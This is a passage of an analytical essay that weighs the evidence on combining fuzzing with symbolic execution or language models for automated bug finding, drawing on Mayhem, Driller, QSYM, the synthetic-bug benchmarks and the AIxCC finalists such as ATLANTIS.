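This makes the shares a poor guide to what each engine contributed, because the same 67/33 split is consistent with very different results for the fuzzer alone. Suppose there were 100 bugs (Brumley gives no total), 67 found by the fuzzer and 33 by symbolic execution. Without symbolic execution, the fuzzer might still have found all 100, 33 of them a little later. Or it might have missed those 33 and most of its own 67 as well, because it reached them only from inputs that the solver had supplied.

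A direct test would run Mayhem on the same programs with both engines, with only the fuzzer, and with only the symbolic executor, using the same total processor time in each case. Brumley reports no such test.

Mayhem's contest win doesn't prove that the combination finds more bugs either, because most of the other entrants also combined the two techniques, and Brumley says the scores were not very far apart. He considers repair and decision-making as important as finding bugs. As soon as a program arrived, Mayhem began generating regression tests, which it replayed on each repaired version to check that the repair had not broken the program or slowed it down. It prepared several repairs, measured them, and sometimes kept the original because a repair would slow the program too much.

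Mayhem then competed against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. Brumley recalls that the winning team suspected one line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem built an exploit by analyzing the program's branches and state. This is some evidence for symbolic execution, but it is a single case, and it concerns exploiting a bug more than finding one.

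### Driller with and without its solver

Stephens and colleagues compared AFL alone, a symbolic executor alone, and Driller. They tested 126 of the 131 programs from the qualifying event, leaving out five in which several binaries communicate. They gave each program up to 24 hours, as in the contest, and confirmed every crash with the contest's own tools. The symbolic executor drew heavily on the 2012 Mayhem and merged paths as veritesting does, so the test also bears on techniques Avgerinos helped develop.

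| Set-up | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Crashed by at least one of these two | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

Driller crashed every program that either technique had crashed alone, and six that neither had. It crashed nine more programs than AFL alone, an increase of 13 per cent (the paper gives 12). All nine were among the 41 programs on which AFL got stuck. angr produced 101 new inputs for 13 of those programs and none for the other 28. Using those inputs, AFL crashed nine of the 13.

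On the 13 programs where angr did help, the combination reached much more code than AFL alone. AFL alone found 28 per cent of all the jumps between blocks recorded in those programs. angr's inputs added 15 per cent, and AFL's later mutations of those inputs added 57 per cent.

AFL made the final discovery in all nine extra programs. If we counted as Brumley does, fuzzing would therefore get credit for all 77 programs and symbolic execution for none, even though Driller would have missed nine of them without angr.

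The comparison was not perfectly fair, because Driller could use 64 more processor cores than AFL running by itself. This probably matters little on the programs where AFL was stuck, since a few more cores barely improve the odds of guessing a four-byte number. The paper also gives only one result for each set-up, even though fuzzing results depend partly on chance.

The top-scoring team in the qualifying event also crashed 77 programs. The paper doesn't name the team, so the equal count doesn't show a tie with Mayhem. Stephens and colleagues call the comparison only indicative because they had more time to prepare than the competitors.

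### Eight fuzzers and 83 years of computing

In a larger study, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) gave eight fuzzers equal resources and ran them on 20 targets for a total of 733,000 processor hours. Most of the bugs were artificial ones that a tool had inserted into real programs. A typical one crashes the program only if four bytes of the input match a fixed value.

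QSYM, the hybrid fuzzer that runs its symbolic executor alongside AFL, did best, finding the most bugs on ten of the 16 targets that the study ranked in detail. Each fuzzer normally had two processors. QSYM used one for its symbolic executor and the other for AFL, while plain AFL used both for fuzzing. Comparing QSYM with plain AFL is therefore close to the missing test on Mayhem, in which the fuzzer gets the processor time that the solver would have used.

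But a much simpler method also worked very well. The team extracted the constants from each compiled program and gave them to AFL as a dictionary, a list of values to try in its mutations. With the dictionary, AFL could copy a four-byte number from the program without needing a solver to work it out, and it found 655 of 861 bugs instead of 15.

Some of the inserted bugs depend on a calculation, and there the dictionary is less help. One, in the network tool tcpdump, crashes if three values x, y and z from the input satisfy

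xy − z = 0xe2d6e451.

QSYM found the bug in a median of about two and a quarter hours. AFL found it only in the week-long runs, after a median of three days. The equation is easier to satisfy than it looks, because if y is 1 and z is 0, x only has to equal the constant, which was in AFL's dictionary. Angora was the fastest, at about 100 seconds. It tracks which input bytes affect a comparison and doesn't use symbolic execution, so a tool can get past such a check without a solver.

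The programs also contained at least 50 known bugs that their developers had made by accident. None of the eight fuzzers found any of them, partly because of the experiment's set-up. Most of these bugs corrupt memory without causing an immediate crash, and the team had not switched on the tool that detects this. All 17 bugs in one version of tcpdump needed command-line options that the experiment did not use.

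The real bugs were also harder to reach. Across three programs, about 85 per cent of the artificial bugs were at most one jump away from code that fuzzers reached easily. In the database SQLite, inputs that trigger the known bugs run through 10,454 blocks of code, 3,507 of which the fuzzers never reached. In the program file, the fuzzers missed only 13 blocks, but these lay behind text comparisons that even the hybrid fuzzers could not pass. Improved versions of two ordinary fuzzers later found three of the four known bugs in file, though only occasionally.

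*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey that covers Driller and QSYM, concludes that constraint solving measurably improves testing when a tool combines it with feedback from running the program. The two experiments support this conclusion for contest programs and artificial bugs. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary software whose developers have already fuzzed it for years.

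### "2x more bugs"

Bugcrowd's *Mayhem Code Security*, a data sheet for the commercial product, claims that combining its fuzzer with symbolic execution finds "2x more bugs than fuzzing alone". It doesn't describe a test or identify the programs or fuzzer the figure refers to.

The contest figures don't show that the combination finds twice as many bugs as fuzzing alone. If Mayhem without symbolic execution had missed only the 33 per cent of bugs credited to that engine, the full system would have found one and a half times as many as the fuzzer alone. For it to have found twice as many, a quarter of the bugs credited to the fuzzer must also have depended on help from the solver. That is possible, given Brumley's account of how the engines worked together, but he doesn't give a number. In Driller's test the ratio was 1.13.

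A ratio of two could be right for some programs. AFL's results with and without a dictionary show how much such ratios depend on the baseline, because any method of finding magic numbers looks very effective compared with a fuzzer that has none. The claim can't be counted as evidence without the test behind it.

### The case for spending everything on fuzzing

Marcel Böhme, who co-wrote *Fuzzing*, has argued that fast random tests can beat slow systematic ones, even if each systematic test is much better. If a fuzzer makes 1,000 runs a second and a solver takes five seconds to produce an input, the fuzzer makes 5,000 runs for each solver input. If one run in 2,000 reaches new code, the fuzzer reaches new code two or three times in those five seconds, while the solver does so at most once.

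But the odds fall below one in 2,000 as the fuzzer uses up the easy discoveries, and in this example the solver overtakes the fuzzer once fewer than one guess in 5,000 succeeds. Böhme's argument is therefore a good reason to fuzz first and keep the solver for checks on which the fuzzer makes no progress. It counts against using a solver at all only if such checks are rare or the solver usually fails on them too. Driller's results give some support to both conditions, since AFL crashed 68 programs without help and angr could not help with 28 of the 41 on which AFL got stuck.

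Symbolic execution is harder to apply in practice to ordinary software, which lacks the simplified operating system that made the contest's programs easier to model. In *ATLANTIS*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) tried SymCC, the compiler-based symbolic executor, on 411 open-source C and C++ projects that compiled normally. With SymCC, 161 of them failed to compile.

They also found that SymCC had models for only about 30 functions of the standard C library. When a program calls a function without a model, such as one that receives data from a network, the executor can stop tracking which values depend on the input. It then treats those values as fixed and can't solve for them.

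Engineering work at least partly solved both problems. After repairs, 409 of the 411 projects compiled. The team used a language model to write the missing function models and added 13 of them, though people had to correct its frequent mistakes. But this work took time that could have gone into the fuzzer, which already ran on all 411 projects.

### A second contest

The *ATLANTIS* report describes the winning system in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA held from 2023 to 2025. The systems again had to find and repair bugs without human help, but they worked on real open-source software in C and Java, had the source code, and could use large language models. Seven teams, not including ForAllSecure, reached the final in the summer of 2025. Each had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

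*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include members of Team Atlanta, which built ATLANTIS, compared all seven systems. All seven ran fuzzers in parallel, but the paper's table of techniques lists only Team Atlanta as using concolic execution. The finalists without it included Trail of Bits, which had built its own symbolic executor for Cyberdyne, and Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish. Shellphish's new system had 53 components, so the team did not leave out concolic execution to keep the system simple.

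Team Atlanta kept records of which module produced each bug-triggering input. The largest part of its system, which handled both languages, produced 84 of the 118 inputs that passed the contest's automatic check:

| Where the final input came from | Inputs | Share of all 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzer | 58 | 49.2% |
| Seeds supplied with the program | 9 | 7.6% |
| Language model describing the input format | 8 | 6.8% |
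| Language-model agents looking for bugs | 7 | 5.9% |
| Concolic fuzzer | 2 | 1.7% |
| Language model listing useful values | 0 | 0% |

The 1.7 per cent figure has the same defect as Brumley's 33. Kim and colleagues warn that the table shows only final finds, and that in trial rounds each module opened up code where others, including the ordinary fuzzer, later found bugs. The figure also leaves out a separate concolic engine in the team's Java module, and it counts inputs, some of which trigger the same bug. By the official score, the team found 43 of 70 bugs.

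Even so, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite the figure in *OSS-CRS*, where they adapted the winning system to run on a single machine and left out its concolic engines. They say they did so because of compatibility problems, and use the 1.7 per cent to argue that the loss should be small. The reduced system found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, so it is useful without concolic execution. But they did not also run it with the concolic engines, so the effect of removing them remains unknown.

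Chin and colleagues also note that the contest offered no way to credit results to individual techniques. Differences in reliability also make the comparison less clear. According to Zhang and colleagues, the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final, and a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have placed in the top three.

### Language models and the solver's job

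To see how hard the bugs were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on 63 of them, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each test program. They repeated this three times and counted a bug as found if any run found it. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 bugs in C but only four of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34. Together, the finalists found 22 bugs that the fuzzer missed.

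To reach many of these 22, an input had to pass the kind of check that a team in 2016 would have given to a constraint solver. Some inputs had to match a text pattern. Others had to be correct after the program decompressed them or decoded a web address, or had to be a valid PDF file containing a particular kind of form.

Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of these finds. They reason that nearly every team already had parallel fuzzing and few had improved it in other ways, yet most teams beat the plain fuzzer. Their best example is FuzzingBrain, which added only language models to parallel fuzzing and still found several bugs that the fuzzer had missed. They inferred the language models' contribution from what the teams built, since nobody reran the systems with the models switched off. The comparison is also between one fuzzer and the combined results of seven systems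 with far larger budgets.

A language model reads the source code, infers what the input should look like, and usually writes a short Python program to generate it. The result may be wrong, whereas a constraint solver's answer is correct if its model of the program is correct. But a solver has to express decompression as a huge set of conditions on individual bits, while a language model's script can call the standard compression routine. A wrong guess wastes only one run of the fuzzer, as with QSYM's unreliable answers.

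In most of the systems, language models and fuzzers worked together much as the solver and fuzzer did in Mayhem and Driller. Four teams asked a language model for new inputs when the fuzzer could not get past a piece of code, which is almost exactly when Driller calls angr. Five gave the fuzzer the language model's attempts, including failed ones, because an input that nearly triggers a bug is a good seed.

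Fuzzing was much harder to replace. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models only for supporting work, such as generating seeds. It spent about $1,100 on language models, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400. It found 41 of the 70 bugs, two fewer than the winner. A plain fuzzer could find many bugs in the later rounds, which helped the team's total.

Neither the laboratory fuzzer nor any finalist found the remaining seven of the 63 bugs. Two were in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and could be triggered only by an input that still worked after cryptographic calculations. The language models repeatedly got these calculations wrong, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models need other tools to check their work. One calculation consisted of bit shifts and exclusive-or operations, which constraint solvers usually handle well. The other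 used AES encryption, which can be too hard for a solver as well. Team Atlanta had both a solver and language models but missed both bugs. Its language models dated from mid-2025, so the failure is weak evidence about what current ones can do.
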